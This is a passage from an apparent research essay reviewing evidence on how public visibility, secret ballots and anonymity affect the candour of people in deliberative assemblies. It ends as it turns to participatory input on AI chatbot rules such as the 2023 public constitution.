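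Braghieri tested how much information was lost when students answered publicly by checking how well their answers predicted other things about them, such as their political ideology and how much they would anonymously give to a women's organisation. Mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, was 25% to 50% lower for public answers than for private ones. Even a sophisticated reader would therefore have learned considerably less about the students from their public answers.

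Real listeners, who were other students paid for accuracy, did worse than that. They predicted the average shift fairly well but misjudged which students accounted for it. Most did not recognize that the shift differed mainly by political ideology, and many expected larger shifts among white and male students, which the data did not show. An AI developer reading a transcript would probably have the same difficulty, since she may suspect that some participants were being polite without knowing which ones.

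Braghieri repeated the experiment from May to August 2023, in a further wave registered in *PC 3* (Braghieri, 2023). In the combined plan for both waves, Braghieri describes the public condition more bluntly, stating that answers go to other participants with names attached. The final article, Braghieri (2024), kept the main conclusions that public and private attitudes differed and that the public ones were less informative. *Political Opinions Under Pressure* (Orlando), a news item from Braghieri's university, reports that the published study covered a second campus, San Diego, and put the loss of information at 30% to 50%. Independents and Republicans again shifted more than Democrats.

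This replication is helpful, but it comes from the same researcher, and both campuses are liberal and in California. On a conservative campus, we would expect answers to shift in the other direction, perhaps by a different amount. The hint about names was also fairly subtle, so students might well have changed their answers more if they had had to read them aloud.

### What makes the effect large

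Topic sensitivity is the clearest predictor of how much votes and answers change. Answers to Braghieri's placebo statements did not change, and Funk's health-care votes showed almost no gap, although the audiences were the same as for the sensitive topics. In Braghieri's study, the effect also tended to be larger for statements that other students had judged more sensitive.

The sensitivity of a topic affects people's answers only if others may learn what they said. In the online appendix to the published article, Braghieri models this by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1, the sensitivity of the topic and the share of the relevant audience that will learn of the answer. In the model, everyone tells the truth when the product is below a certain threshold, and some people misreport when it is above. People could therefore answer honestly about a sensitive topic on an untraceable form,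 or about an uncontroversial one on live television. The experiment did not measure where the threshold lies.

For an audience to change people's answers, they also need to know what it approves of. The best evidence comes from experiments in the economist Stefano Fiorin's dissertation, in which participants could earn a bonus by authorising a donation to an anti-immigration organisation. Those who expected the surveyor to observe their decision accepted less often than those who expected to stay anonymous. The difference disappeared when participants came to think that Donald Trump was more popular, either because of information from the researchers or because he won the 2016 election. People no longer seemed sure that supporting the organisation was disreputable. An audience effect measured in one year may therefore be out of date a few years later.

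The evidence on identifiable speakers is harder to interpret. In the voting experiment, announcing the totals of a secret ballot did not significantly change how often A voters chose the prosocial party, but showing how each person voted did. Braghieri's public condition likewise replaced combined results with individual answers that might include names. In both cases, individual answers and the identities of the people who gave them were revealed together, so neither comparison shows how much anonymity would help if the audience still read every answer.

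More publicity does not necessarily increase approved behaviour, either. In *Moral Licensing*, Hong, Tirole and Zhang use a model and a laboratory experiment to argue that people who behave well in public may then feel entitled to behave more selfishly in private. If values work similarly, an organiser who collects a private answer right after a public one could overestimate the audience effect, because answering in public may have made the private answer less generous.

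Finally, an audience can change answers only if some participants privately disagree with the respectable position. It would probably have little effect on an assembly about whether a chatbot should give shorter answers, but could have quite a large effect on one about whether it should make jokes about ethnic groups, with participants' names on display. None of these studies asked about AI, so the size of the effect in such assemblies is still a guess, but 5 to 10 percentage points on a sensitive yes-or-no question would be in line with the results from Switzerland and California.

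## Does a secret ballot change what a deliberating group concludes?

The voters and students in the previous section answered without discussing anything first. Members of an assembly talk for hours before they vote, so most have already revealed their positions by then. A secret ballot might still free them to vote against the prevailing view, or it might come too late to make a difference.

Grönlund, Setälä and Herne (2008), in *Deliberation and Civic Virtue*, note that organisers of deliberative polls either ask for no group decision or take it by secret ballot, mostly because of the risk of group pressure. The researchers ran an experiment in which only some groups had this protection.

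### A Finnish experiment on nuclear power

In November 2006, researchers brought together 135 citizens for a day to discuss whether Finland should build a sixth nuclear power plant. They had invited a random sample of 2,500 voters from the Turku region, of whom 592 returned a survey and 244 volunteered. Participants took a quiz, read a briefing, and questioned two supporters and two opponents of nuclear power. They then split into 12 randomly assigned groups of 10 to 13 people. Each member named a viewpoint for the group to discuss, and moderators stepped in only when necessary, for example if someone dominated the conversation.

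After three hours, six of the groups decided by secret ballot. Members could vote yes, vote no or hand in a blank paper. The other six groups wrote a common statement, following fixed steps that steered them toward viewpoints and facts they could all accept. They did not have to agree about the plant itself. Finally, everyone individually filled in a questionnaire that repeated the questions from September.

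*Citizen Deliberation on Nuclear Power* (Setälä, Grönlund and Herne, 2010) compares groups that wrote a statement together with groups that voted by secret ballot. If writing a statement together puts people under pressure, opinions should have changed differently in the two kinds of group. Setälä and her colleagues found no systematic difference in opinion change or in their indicators of social pressure.

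Grönlund and colleagues did find that people in the common-statement groups learned more. Participants retook a ten-question quiz on energy at the end of the day, and the briefing had answered only six of the questions. The common-statement groups gained more on the other four, so they probably picked up the answers from the experts or from one another. The researchers suspect that having to produce a text led to more thorough discussion. People may therefore learn less with a secret ballot, if knowing that they will never have to agree on anything makes them put less effort into finding out what the others know.

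With 135 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate audience effect. Suppose the true difference between the two procedures was 0.24 standard deviations, the shift Braghieri found among students in California. Comparing two sets of about 67 people on one question would detect that difference less than a third of the time. Looking at changes in each person's answer raises the chance of detection, but the influence of group members on one another lowers it, because there were only six groups on each side.

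The two procedures also differed in more than visibility, since only one set of groups had to negotiate a text. Members of both sets had spent three hours giving their views in front of the same people, and nobody had to declare a final yes or no aloud. A show of hands would have been a more direct comparison with the secret ballot, but no group voted that way.

The privacy of the questionnaires also matters, because the researchers used them to measure opinion in both sets of groups. They compared each participant's answers over several months and knew what kinds of people failed to return the last form. They could evidently link the forms to one another, and probably to the people they had invited, so the answers were at best confidential in the sense used here. Participants also completed the main questionnaire at the end of the group session, perhaps with the others still around them.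 If they felt watched, this would have happened in both sets of groups, and comparing the two would not reveal the effect.

Other answers on the same form give some reason to think the pressure was mild. Ten of the 12 groups started the day with a clear majority on one side, usually in favour of the plant. Participants outside these majorities were about as likely as those in them to say that they could present their views satisfactorily and that the group had treated everyone's views with respect.

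### Small groups in 21 deliberative polls

A much larger dataset comes from deliberative polls, where participants never vote as a group. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues combined 21 of these polls, held in Britain, the United States, Australia, Bulgaria, China and the European Union. The polls included 372 small groups and 2,601 group-issue pairs, each pair being one group's opinions on one issue. Participants answered anonymous questionnaires before and after the discussions, and the researchers converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

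They reasoned that people who seek approval and avoid disagreement will move closer together, and that the group as a whole will drift further toward the side it already favours. The two measures are:

homogenization = standard deviation before − standard deviation after

polarization = (average after − average before) × side

Here "side" is +1 if the group's average started above the midpoint of 0.5 and −1 if it started below. Homogenization is positive when opinions become more alike. Polarization is positive when the average moves toward the end of the scale it started closer to, and negative when it moves the other way. The paper's term for negative polarization is "moderation".

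Average homogenization was 0.013. Two people in a group of 20 moving a tenth of the scale toward the middle would produce a slightly larger figure. Average polarization was −0.022, so groups moderated a little more than they polarized. Opinions converged in about 60% of the pairs and polarized in 45%. Luskin and colleagues also checked whether groups moved toward the initial opinions of their male, better-educated or richer members, as might happen if other members deferred to them. These averages were also close to zero.

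These small figures are compatible with people changing their minds. Ignoring direction, a group's average opinion moved by 0.092, though some of this is noise, since random changes by individuals would produce an average movement of about 0.05 in groups of 15. The researchers conclude that participants were mainly weighing arguments, because social pressure would have produced stronger homogenization and polarization.

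This is decent evidence that groups don't routinely talk themselves into extreme positions. It is much weaker evidence against an audience effect, because a shared idea of the respectable answer can raise measured polarization in one group and lower it in another. For example, participants in two groups might all think the respectable answer lies near 1. If the first group's average moves from 0.6 to 0.7, that counts as polarization of 0.1. If the second group's average moves from 0.4 to 0.5, that counts as moderation of 0.1. Average polarization is then zero, although both groups moved by the same amount toward the same answer. If every participant moved by exactly 0.1, homogenization is also zero.

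Homogenization is more informative if the pull is stronger on people who are further from the respectable answer, as in the earlier formula, where w is the weight of being seen. The value that fitted the California students, w = 0.5, would reduce a typical standard deviation from 0.245 to 0.163. This reduction of 0.082 is about six times the homogenization in the deliberative polls. A pull that strong therefore did not affect answers on the final questionnaires, unless learning happened to spread opinions apart by a similar amount.

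If participants believed that the questionnaires were anonymous, we should not expect pressure at the table to have affected their answers. The polls recorded only these private answers, so the data would not show whether a participant praised a policy at the table and then rejected it on the form. No poll used a questionnaire with publicly visible answers, so we have nothing to compare the private ones with. We can conclude from the results that any pressure at the table mostly did not carry over into the forms as convergence or polarization, but not how strong it was while people were talking.

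### The case against a show of hands

Luskin and colleagues think the design of deliberative polls helps explain their results. Moderators do not ask for a group decision, and they firmly discourage any public statement of a final opinion before the end, including votes and shows of hands. When organisers have measured opinion midway, they have used confidential questionnaires and kept the results from participants.

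The rule separates conclusions from the reasons behind them. A participant may say that if a chatbot refuses medical questions, people without a doctor will get no answer, but the moderator would rather she not say that she is voting against the restriction. Others can assess her reason, while her vote mainly shows them which side is winning. Luskin and colleagues regard a show of hands as a subtler version of asking the group to agree, since it gives people an incentive to join an emerging majority.

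They cite earlier research in support, but they cannot test the rule with their own data because all the polls followed it. They acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence on the effects of individual design features, and suggest experiments that vary them. Deliberative polls also select participants and assign them to groups at random, so each group tends to contain a range of views. This alone might prevent much of the convergence that occurs in other formats.

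### Committees whose members want to look competent

Economists have varied visibility more cleanly, but mostly to study a different kind of participant. In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Fehrler and Hughes (2015) studied committee members who care about their careers, using 132 students in Zurich who played the members for money.

Two students formed a committee to decide whether a hidden jar was red or blue, while a third observed. Each committee member had a one-in-four chance of being an expert, who knew the jar's colour. Non-experts saw a single ball that matched the jar only 55% of the time. The two members told each other which colour they had seen, chatted for about 90 seconds and voted. The decision was blue unless both voted red. Afterwards the observer learned the correct colour and estimated how likely each member was to be an expert. Members earned more the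 higher this estimate was, so they were paid for looking competent rather than for being right.

The researchers compared three levels of secrecy. In the most secret version, the observer saw only the joint decision. In the second, the observer also saw how each member had voted. In the most open version, the observer also saw the chat and earlier messages.

| | Only the decision visible | Votes visible | Votes and discussion visible |
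|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions, all jars | 27.0% | 30.8% | 33.3% |
| Wrong decisions, red jar | 25.8% | 46.1% | 50.7% |
| Wrong decisions, blue jar | 28.3% | 15.5% | 15.8% |
| False claims, as a share of all claims to be an expert | 0.7% | 7.8% | 51.4% |

When the observer could follow the chat, non-experts were reluctant to admit that they were not experts. About half of all claims to be an expert were false, and the real experts became hard to recognise. The members then found it more difficult to agree on red, so blue won by default more often. That made them worse at recognising red jars but better at recognising blue ones. The drop in honesty is much clearer than the overall increase in errors, from 27% to 33%, which is small compared with the statistical uncertainty, so "kills" in the paper's title is a strong word.

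Making the votes public affected what experts said in private discussion. When only the votes were visible, experts misreported the colour they had seen 19% of the time, but they never did so when both stages were secret. An expert looks better if the other member votes for the wrong colour, and she could mislead that person without the observer noticing. The experiment did not test an open discussion followed by a secret vote, which is closer to what many assemblies do.

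*Public versus Secret Voting in Committees* (Mattozzi and Nakaguma, 2022) adds a reason to prefer open votes. In its model, members also have a personal stake in one of the options, and they may abstain. A competent member tempted to vote for her own benefit has more reason to choose the correct option if others can see her vote. An incompetent member would often do best to abstain and leave the decision to those who know more, but a visible abstention makes her look ignorant. The paper's laboratory results fit both predictions. Informed subjects voted correctly more often in public when personal stakes were high, and uninformed subjects abstained more often in secret when stakes were low.

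The best-known case outside the laboratory is the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States. Until 1993 it published its members' votes but not transcripts of their discussions. Fehrler and Hughes describe two studies, one by Meade and Stasavage and one by Swank and colleagues, that present evidence that deliberation changed after the committee decided to publish records of its meetings. The studies use the same data to support different models of why this happened, so the change alone does not show what motivated members. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the committee, had warned that members would settle their positions in private conversations and use the meeting only to announce them. In that case, the published records would leave out the actual deliberation.

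All of this evidence concerns officials with careers to protect, or students playing their role. Assembly participants usually serve only briefly and won't be promoted for sounding clever. They also have no correct colour to identify when they discuss what an AI system should value. The reluctance to look ignorant may apply to them more than the other findings do. Someone who doesn't understand how a chatbot works may not admit it if the developer's engineers are in the room, and the group then won't learn that it needs an explanation.

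### Villages in Mozambique

An experiment in northern Mozambique comes closest to comparing a secret ballot with a show of hands among ordinary citizens who have first discussed the question. The master's thesis *Direct Democracy, Policy Preferences, and Civic Attitudes* (Borne, 2023) analyses meetings held in 50 communities in Cabo Delgado province in 2017, as part of a larger research project. Participants drew numbers to form working groups of roughly five to ten people. Each group had to choose three priorities for local investment, and the organisers told participants the authorities would hear the results.

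One group in each community deliberated with the local chief, who usually presented the decision. The second discussed the options without him and voted secretly on slips of paper. The third also met without the chief but voted by raising hands.

The secret-ballot groups were 14 percentage points more likely than the chief's groups to put education among their priorities, and 14 points less likely to include health. Borne interprets the result as evidence that secret voting brings decisions closer to what the population wants. There are several reasons for caution:

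- The chief was present in one group and absent from the other, so the comparison combines the effect of the ballot with the effect of removing a powerful listener.
- Both differences are only weakly significant. Borne compared two voting methods with the chief's groups on eight categories of priority, and among 16 such tests we would expect one or two results this strong by chance.
- Poor people might well want both clinics and schools, so a move from one to the other does not clearly show that they had escaped the influence of the elite.

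Comparing the secret ballot with the show of hands avoids the first problem, because the chief was absent from both groups. The two methods did not differ significantly on any priority. The secret-ballot groups were 12 percentage points less likely than the hand-voting groups to choose priorities that matched the chief's, as we would expect if voting by show of hands favours the powerful. But the gap could easily be due to chance, since there were only about 45 groups of each kind.

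The null result also doesn't establish who the relevant audience was. Neighbours who have just discussed wells and schools together may know one another's opinions so well that a secret ballot hides little. They may also have had no strong idea of which answer was respectable, in which case we would expect no audience effect even if votes were public.

### Swiss town meetings

Evidence from Switzerland covers many more decisions, though without random assignment. Strebel and el-Wakil's *The Effect of Open Voting on Local Democracy* compares 1,477 binding local votes since 1999 on municipal mergers. Citizens decided 452 of these by open voting in town meetings and the rest by secret ballot. In the open meetings, results were less contested and closer to what local leaders had proposed, and turnout was lower.

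Strebel and el-Wakil suspect conformity, which would certainly produce this pattern, but the lower turnout suggests another explanation. If opponents of a merger were less willing to give up an evening for a meeting, the open votes would look more harmonious even if everyone who came voted sincerely. Opponents could have stayed away because they feared being seen or because they had children to look after. People at a town meeting have also just heard the case for the merger, often from the leaders who proposed it, so some may have been persuaded. Finally, municipalities that decide in meetings may differ from those that use ballots in ways that affect how people feel about merging.

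Citizens of the canton of Glarus vote on cantonal policy by raising their hands at a yearly open-air assembly, but they vote by secret ballot in national referendums. *Democracy Beyond Secrecy*, by Mueller, Gerber and Schaub, reports a survey of some 800 of these citizens. About 95% said they had never felt pressured when voting by ballot, and the figure for the open assembly was only slightly lower. Fewer than 1% said they felt pressured often or always under either system, and 74% said they never looked at how others were voting before raising their own hand.

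Mueller and colleagues suggest that an assembly of 2,000 to 3,000 people is so large that only those standing nearby can see a person's vote. This would give voters more privacy than they would have at a table of ten. The privacy is only partial, since 38% of respondents said that someone had approached them about how they voted. Most of these respondents had heard from at least one person who disagreed with them.

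The survey also relied on volunteers, who were unusually interested in politics and attended the assembly far more often than average, a bias that more respondents would not correct. Only 7% to 14% of the electorate usually attends, so people who stay away because they dislike voting in public are probably missing from the results. Those who do attend may also conform without feeling pressured. Half of the 18- to 25-year-olds said they at least occasionally looked at others' votes before deciding, but it is hard to tell whether they wanted guidance or approval.

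### Can a private ballot undo earlier exposure?

If people misstate their views only because others are watching, they should vote for their private answers in a secret ballot at the end, whatever they said during the discussion. Fehrler and Hughes's study, in which students played committee members, illustrates why. In its model, a non-expert who announces one colour and then votes for the other reveals that she was unsure. If an observer can see both the announcement and the vote, the non-expert has a reason to stick to her first answer even if she now thinks it is wrong.

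The experiment partly confirmed this. Some non-experts had seen a blue ball, and then heard the other member report red and claim to be an expert. Under secrecy, all of them switched to red, but only 47% did when both votes and discussion were visible. Half of the experts' claims were false by then, so some who didn't switch may not have believed what they heard. A secret ballot removes the embarrassment of changing one's mind, because nobody can compare the vote with the earlier statement.

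A secret ballot does not remove people's wish to see themselves as consistent. In the accountability experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, people who had already rated a policy then produced simpler thoughts that seemed to defend their rating. If Elster is right, a participant who has argued for a rule may also have come to believe in it. Her secret vote would then match her public statements and be her honest opinion at that moment.

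The Finnish experiment gives some indication of how long such changes last. The researchers sent participants another questionnaire in February, about three months after the discussions, and 115 of the 135 returned it. Several changes had faded by then. The share who said they would never take part in illegal direct action had fallen from 73% before the event to about two thirds at the end of the day, but was almost back to its old level in February. Members of the common-statement groups had also left the event slightly more willing to save electricity than members of the ballot groups, and more satisfied with the government and with Finnish democracy. These differences had disappeared too.

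We would expect this if working on a joint text had briefly made people more agreeable. But Grönlund and colleagues compared the two procedures on many questions, so a few differences would probably appear by chance and vanish at the next survey. They say it is hard to tell whether the procedure was responsible.

Other changes lasted. Across both sets of groups, participants were still more willing to save electricity in February than before the event, and even more convinced that other Finns would do so. Grönlund and colleagues considered whether people had just given the socially desirable answer, but took the lasting effect as a sign of a deeper change. This is plausible but not conclusive, because the February form went back to the same researchers, and anyone who had wanted to impress them in November could have done so again. Participants whose opinions on nuclear power had not changed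 were also less likely to return the form, which may make the event's effects look more durable than they were.

The researchers' explanation for the second change suggests how an audience effect could persist even when every ballot is secret. They think the discussion encouraged people to express public-spirited motives, which led others to expect such motives from their fellow citizens. Suppose a man says, mainly because it sounds good, that he would gladly use less electricity. A woman in the group believes him. She had been unwilling to make a sacrifice that nobody else would make, but she now sincerely supports a measure to reduce electricity use. A secret ballot lets him vote according to his real opinion, but she still votes for the measure because of what he said.

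## Does hiding participants' names make them more candid?

Anonymity hides who made a statement but, unlike a secret ballot, lets other participants read it, so they can still answer it, ridicule it or change their minds because of it. An organiser who wants participants to read one another's arguments can't keep those arguments secret, so hiding names is the obvious protection to offer.

Candour here means how closely a person's visible statement matches what they would state in private. Most research on names in online discussion has instead measured civility (whether people insult one another) or the quality of reasoning (whether they give reasons and consider more than one side). A comment can have one of these qualities without the others. "This rule is idiotic, because nobody will use a chatbot that lectures them" is rude, but it contains a reason and may be candid. A courteous paragraph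 full of reasons may defend a view its writer doesn't hold.

### Speaking without consequences

Alfred Moore observed in *Anonymity, Pseudonymity and Deliberation* (2018) that supporters and critics of anonymity both appeal to the fact that it lets people speak without fear of repercussions. He gives the example of a teenager from a repressive religious community, who can talk about his sexuality without revealing who he is. But strangers can also be cruel to him anonymously, which may silence him again.

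Kuran's account of preference falsification supports hiding names. A participant who expects the others to dislike her view risks less by posting it anonymously, and people who privately agree learn that someone else shares their view. They may not be sure how many people do, though, since one person with ten accounts could post ten anonymous objections.

Anonymity may also help readers judge an argument apart from the person making it. If an engineer and a cleaner both comment anonymously on whether a chatbot should give medical advice, neither gets extra credit for status. But readers also can't tell who has relevant experience, and a real name would not necessarily help them. Moore, Fredheim and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberation and Identity Rules*, note that a description such as "38 year old mother of two" can reveal more than a name does.

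The main objection to hiding names is that unnamed speakers don't have to answer for what they say. Some may become abusive, which can make their targets more guarded. Hiding names could therefore make the most aggressive participants more candid and others less so.

The political theorist Hans Asenbaum argues that people who are anonymous conceal one identity and create another, which they use to express private feelings in public. He thinks this tension explains why anonymity gives people contradictory freedoms: inclusion and exclusion, subversion and submission, honesty and deception. On an anonymous forum about AI, for example, a man might admit that he doesn't care whether image generators copy living artists. He could also falsely claim to be an illustrator with 20 years' experience.

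Some research supports including submission in Asenbaum's list, though it may seem out of place there. According to *Anonymity Identity and Lies*, anonymous settings can make people conform more to their group's norms. The theories of image concern described earlier predict the opposite, because observers can't think less of someone they can't identify. Both could be right about different people. A participant who worries about her reputation should speak more freely without a name, while one who wants to be a good member of the group has no such reason to change her answer.

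### Counting the opinions of 112 pupils

*Gender and Public Issues Deliberations in Named and Anonymous Online Environments* (Clark, Bordwell and Avery, 2015) comes closest to measuring candour. In this experiment, 112 pupils from three ninth-grade government classes at a suburban high school in the American Midwest discussed two questions online in groups of about seven: whether people convicted of a felony should lose the right to vote, and whether schools should be allowed to punish off-campus cyberbullying.

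Each discussion lasted two weeks. Half of the groups posted under their real names and half under code names such as "9 Red". For the second question, the pupils joined new groups and switched, so everyone posted both ways. The researchers then counted how often each pupil stated an opinion as her own. Listing arguments for letting felons vote did not count, but "I disagree, I don't want them voting at all" did.

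Pupils expressed an average of 4.35 opinions under their real names and 4.09 under code names, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They wrote about 400 words either way. Yet many said they felt freer under code names. Among the 75 pupils with complete data, the published estimates imply that about two thirds of girls and a fifth of boys were more comfortable sharing opinions that way. When names were visible, but not when they were hidden, one boy whom his teacher rated among the most outspoken pupils noticed himself wondering how particular classmates would react.

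This comfort may not have shown up in the counts because the assignment required at least four posts per discussion, so a nervous pupil could not stay silent. The count also measures only how many opinions pupils voice, so a pupil who voices four respectable opinions without believing any of them gets the same score as one who voices four unpopular ones.

Clark and colleagues could have run a better test with the data they had. Before the discussions, the pupils had rated their agreement with 13 statements, including the two they went on to discuss. Comparing these ratings with the posts would have shown whether pupils' posts matched their ratings more closely when they used code names, but the researchers reported no such comparison and used the ratings to pick topics on which the class disagreed. Even the ratings would not have been fully private, because the teacher was one of the researchers.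 He presumably also knew who "9 Red" was, since the posts were part of a graded assignment, so the code names hid pupils' identities only from their classmates.

One result does appear to favour anonymity. In the second discussion, pupils who had switched from code names to real names expressed 5.09 opinions on average, compared with 4.09 for those who had switched from real names to code names. Clark and colleagues think the first group benefited from practising anonymously. But the gap might instead mean that people state more opinions when their names are visible. The first discussion counts somewhat against this explanation, because names made no significant difference there.

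### Manners and reasoning

In November 2013, Strandberg and Berg ran an online experiment with 50 people in Finland. They varied whether participants knew one another's identities and whether participants discussed in real time or posted at any time. The quality of discussion improved most when people could post whenever they liked. Identifiability had only a weak effect.

However, an experiment with about 25 people on each side can reliably detect only very large effects. To have an 80% chance of being detected, the true difference would have to be about 0.8 standard deviations, more than three times the shift Braghieri found among students in California. Names could therefore still matter a fair amount, despite the Finnish result. Another experiment, *The impact of anonymity and issue controversiality*, also found that anonymity does not necessarily lower the quality of discussion.

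For *Beyond Anonymity*, Lecheler, Jaidka and colleagues built a social media platform that let them vary personal and political anonymity separately. On such a platform, someone can use a pseudonym but still display a party loyalty, as Twitter users do when they put #MAGA in their profiles. In discussions of gun rights, the researchers found no support for the idea that personal anonymity makes people less civil. *Behind Anonymity* (2022), a summary from the National University of Singapore, adds that unnamed people were less uncivil when their group identity was visible.

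The summary offers two possible reasons. Without names, other cues such as party may matter more, or people may read less carefully and engage less. Either would be a problem for an organiser who wants to know what individuals value, because participants may be speaking as members of their party in the first case and have partly stopped paying attention in the second. The researchers also caution against measuring a discussion's quality by its civility, because rude comments were only slightly less rational than polite ones.

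Rhee and Kim's field experiment, published in 2009, suggests that organisers may have to choose between more participation and discussion that observers rate highly. As Moore and colleagues describe it, Korean voters discussing politics online before an election participated more when they could post anonymously, but outside observers rated the discussion higher when participants could see cues about one another's identity. If anonymity draws in people who would otherwise have said nothing, the average post may get worse while the range of opinions comes closer to what the whole group privately thinks, and a quality rating would reflect only the first change.

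### A news site that changed its rules twice

In comparisons between websites, comments have usually been more civil where people use their real names. Rowe, for example, found in 2014 that comments on the Washington Post's own site, which allowed anonymity, were less civil than comments on the newspaper's Facebook page. But people choose where to comment, and those who want to be hostile may prefer the anonymous site.

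Moore and colleagues avoided some of this problem by following a single site, the Huffington Post, as it changed its rules. They distinguish three things that everyday talk of "anonymity" runs together. Traceability is whether anyone can link a comment to a real person. Durability is how hard it is to drop one identity and pick up another. Connectedness is whether a statement follows its author into other parts of her life, such as her family or her job. The site's two changes affected mainly durability and connectedness:

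| Period | Name beside the comment | Getting a new identity | Who may see the comment | Complexity of comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until December 2013 | Any chosen name | Easy | Readers of the site | Starting level |
| December 2013 to June 2014 | Any chosen name, with new accounts verified through Facebook | Harder | Readers of the site | Higher |
| From June 2014 | Facebook name and picture | Harder | Readers, and possibly friends and relatives | Lower again |

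The researchers collected more than 45 million comments and used a computer program to score them for cognitive complexity, much the same quality that Tetlock and colleagues scored in their subjects' notes. The program counted long words and terms such as "because", "should" and "perhaps", which raised the score, and negations and terms such as "absolutely", which lowered it.

After the first change, the average score rose by 0.24 points among the 47,657 people who had commented both before and after it. This is a small effect, because the score adds up ten standardised word counts. If these were unrelated to one another, the standard deviation across individual comments would be about 3.2 points, more than ten times the increase. The average for all commenters apparently rose by more, about 0.6 points. Much of that larger rise may therefore have come from trolls and duplicate accounts disappearing,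 although Moore and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.

The second change, to real names, lowered the score. The researchers could follow only the 8,805 people who had already been showing their Facebook picture on the site. These commenters probably minded identification least, and many had little anonymity left to lose. For them, the main change was the audience. Moore and colleagues suggest that people may have begun writing for their friends instead of for strangers who disagreed with them, but call this explanation speculative. No part of the site kept the old rules for comparison, and the researchers don't know whether moderation changed at the same time.

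We can't tell from the scores whether anyone became less candid. A woman who softens her opinions because her relatives might read them will probably write "perhaps" more often and "absolutely" less often. Her score would go up, even though her comments reflected her private views less accurately.

The middle period of the study is the more useful part for an organiser. Participants in an assembly could each keep one invented name throughout. Others could then ask "9 Red" to explain what she wrote the day before, and she couldn't escape a bad reputation by making a new account, but her statements wouldn't be tied to her real name. We don't yet know whether this makes people more honest.

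### Moving a discussion online changes too much at once

Comparing a meeting in a room with an online discussion may not isolate the effect of anonymity. The Finnish discussion of nuclear power described in the previous section allows such a comparison because researchers later repeated it online. *The challenge of deliberative democracy online* (Grönlund, Strandberg and Himmelroos, 2009) reports that the two versions had quite similar outcomes.

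Visibility could still make a difference. Online and physical events can differ in who takes part, when they happen and how people communicate, as well as in how much participants see of one another. If being less visible made participants bolder but a poorer conversation gave them less to say, the two effects could cancel out.

A large difference would be just as hard to interpret. Clark and colleagues cite a study by Busbin of a school class in which girls did 6.5% of the talking in one face-to-face discussion but accounted for 36% of participation online. Whether or not her name appears beside the text, a girl who is typing can't be interrupted and has time to look things up and revise. Strandberg and Berg found that timing mattered more than identifiability, so a researcher who compared a live meeting with an anonymous forum could easily credit anonymity with an improvement that came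 from having time to think.

### A machine that drafts the group's statement

Software can go further than removing names, by standing between participants so that they don't read one another's words at all. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described a system of this kind in 2024, the Habermas Machine. It works with small groups on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each participant writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and reasons, which goes to the machine.
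2. A language model drafts a set of possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick the best ones.
4. Participants rank these themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The machine produces revised statements, and the participants rank those too.

A round takes about 15 minutes. Participants endorsed the machine's statements more strongly than those written by human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards.

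This protects participants from each other in a way that is closer to secrecy than to anonymity, because they see a blend of opinions and not each other's paragraphs. A participant therefore has little reason to be polite, but she might have a reason to exaggerate if she thinks a stronger opinion will move the statement toward her view. The system combines rankings partly to limit this, since a ranking records only which draft someone prefers and not how strongly.

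The experiments tested whether people could find common ground, so they don't show whether hiding names made participants' opinions more candid. Even if it did, the machine favours statements it predicts many members will accept, so one person's blunt objection may become a mild reservation in the final text. Readers would then see much the same thing as if she had softened her view for an audience. Participants can object at the critique stage, and after that stage the machine tended to give minority views more than their proportional weight. Its predictions may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, in which case it would misrepresent them however honest they were.

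### Talking to an AI interviewer

People who answer a stranger's questions by telephone, as in the Swiss surveys, may worry about what the stranger thinks of them. They might worry less with an AI interviewer. Two recent studies are relevant, but neither compares what people tell an AI with what they tell a human.

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, built an AI interviewer that talked with people for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on the minimum wage, race and gender in hiring, and the hiring of foreign workers. A language model then picked out relevant passages and estimated how much each person would support a given proposal. Other participants could explore these results on a screen. In an experiment with 181 people, exploring the results increased trust in the process and made decisions seem more legitimate, even to people who disagreed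 with them.

The experiment compared people who took the AI interview with people who took no interview, so we can't tell from it whether participants would have told a human interviewer less. The design also gave participants little protection from one another. They appeared under pseudonyms, but others could read a short biography of each person and play clips of the interview in that person's own voice. A colleague who came across the recording would probably recognise the speaker. In the terms used by Moore and colleagues, participants' identities still had a good deal of connectedness despite the pseudonyms.

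The other study is about who would agree to take part. In February 2025, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, showed 1,850 German adults descriptions of tasks involved in running a deliberation, such as fact-checking and summarising. Each person saw three tasks assigned at random to an AI and three assigned to humans. People were less interested in joining when an AI did the work and expected the discussion to be worse. This reluctance was stronger among those who considered AI risky.

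These answers were about hypothetical events, and curiosity or payment might overcome the reluctance in practice. Still, such reluctance is a particular problem for exercises about AI. If an AI interviewer puts off people who distrust AI, the results would understate the public's distrust, even if the interviewer made those who remain completely candid.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also found that people who attribute human qualities to AI were more open to AI-run formats. So some of the people most willing to talk to an AI interviewer may half expect it to judge them, which complicates the idea that people don't see a machine as an audience.

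### The company behind the machine

Moore and colleagues left traceability out of their analysis, but they end by stressing how much power platforms have over whether people's identities stay hidden. With AI interviewers, whoever runs the system has this power. The interviewer built by Fulay and colleagues used OpenAI's models to transcribe speech, generate replies and read them aloud. If the questions had been about OpenAI's products, any criticism from participants would have gone through the company's own models.

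The company becomes an audience when participants believe someone there will read what they say. A participant who thinks her words only feed into a total may answer much as she would in private. If she imagines an employee reading the transcript, the respectable position becomes whatever she thinks the company wants to hear. She might praise the product to be agreeable, or ask for stricter safety rules than she wants because she assumes a responsible developer would approve. Being seen only by the experimenters did not make Morton and Ou's voters more generous, but a company asking how its chatbot should behave has a stake in the answers.

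Comparing an AI interviewer with a human one would not be enough to show how the expected audience affects candor, because the same company might receive both sets of transcripts. Researchers would also have to vary who participants expect to read the transcripts.

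## Could an audience have shaped the publicly written AI constitution of 2023?

When Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the US public for chatbot rules in 2023, participants answered alone at a screen and never met. They were less exposed to an audience than people in a face-to-face discussion, but they were still writing for strangers to judge, and for an AI developer that planned to train a model on the result.

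### From a survey panel to a trained model

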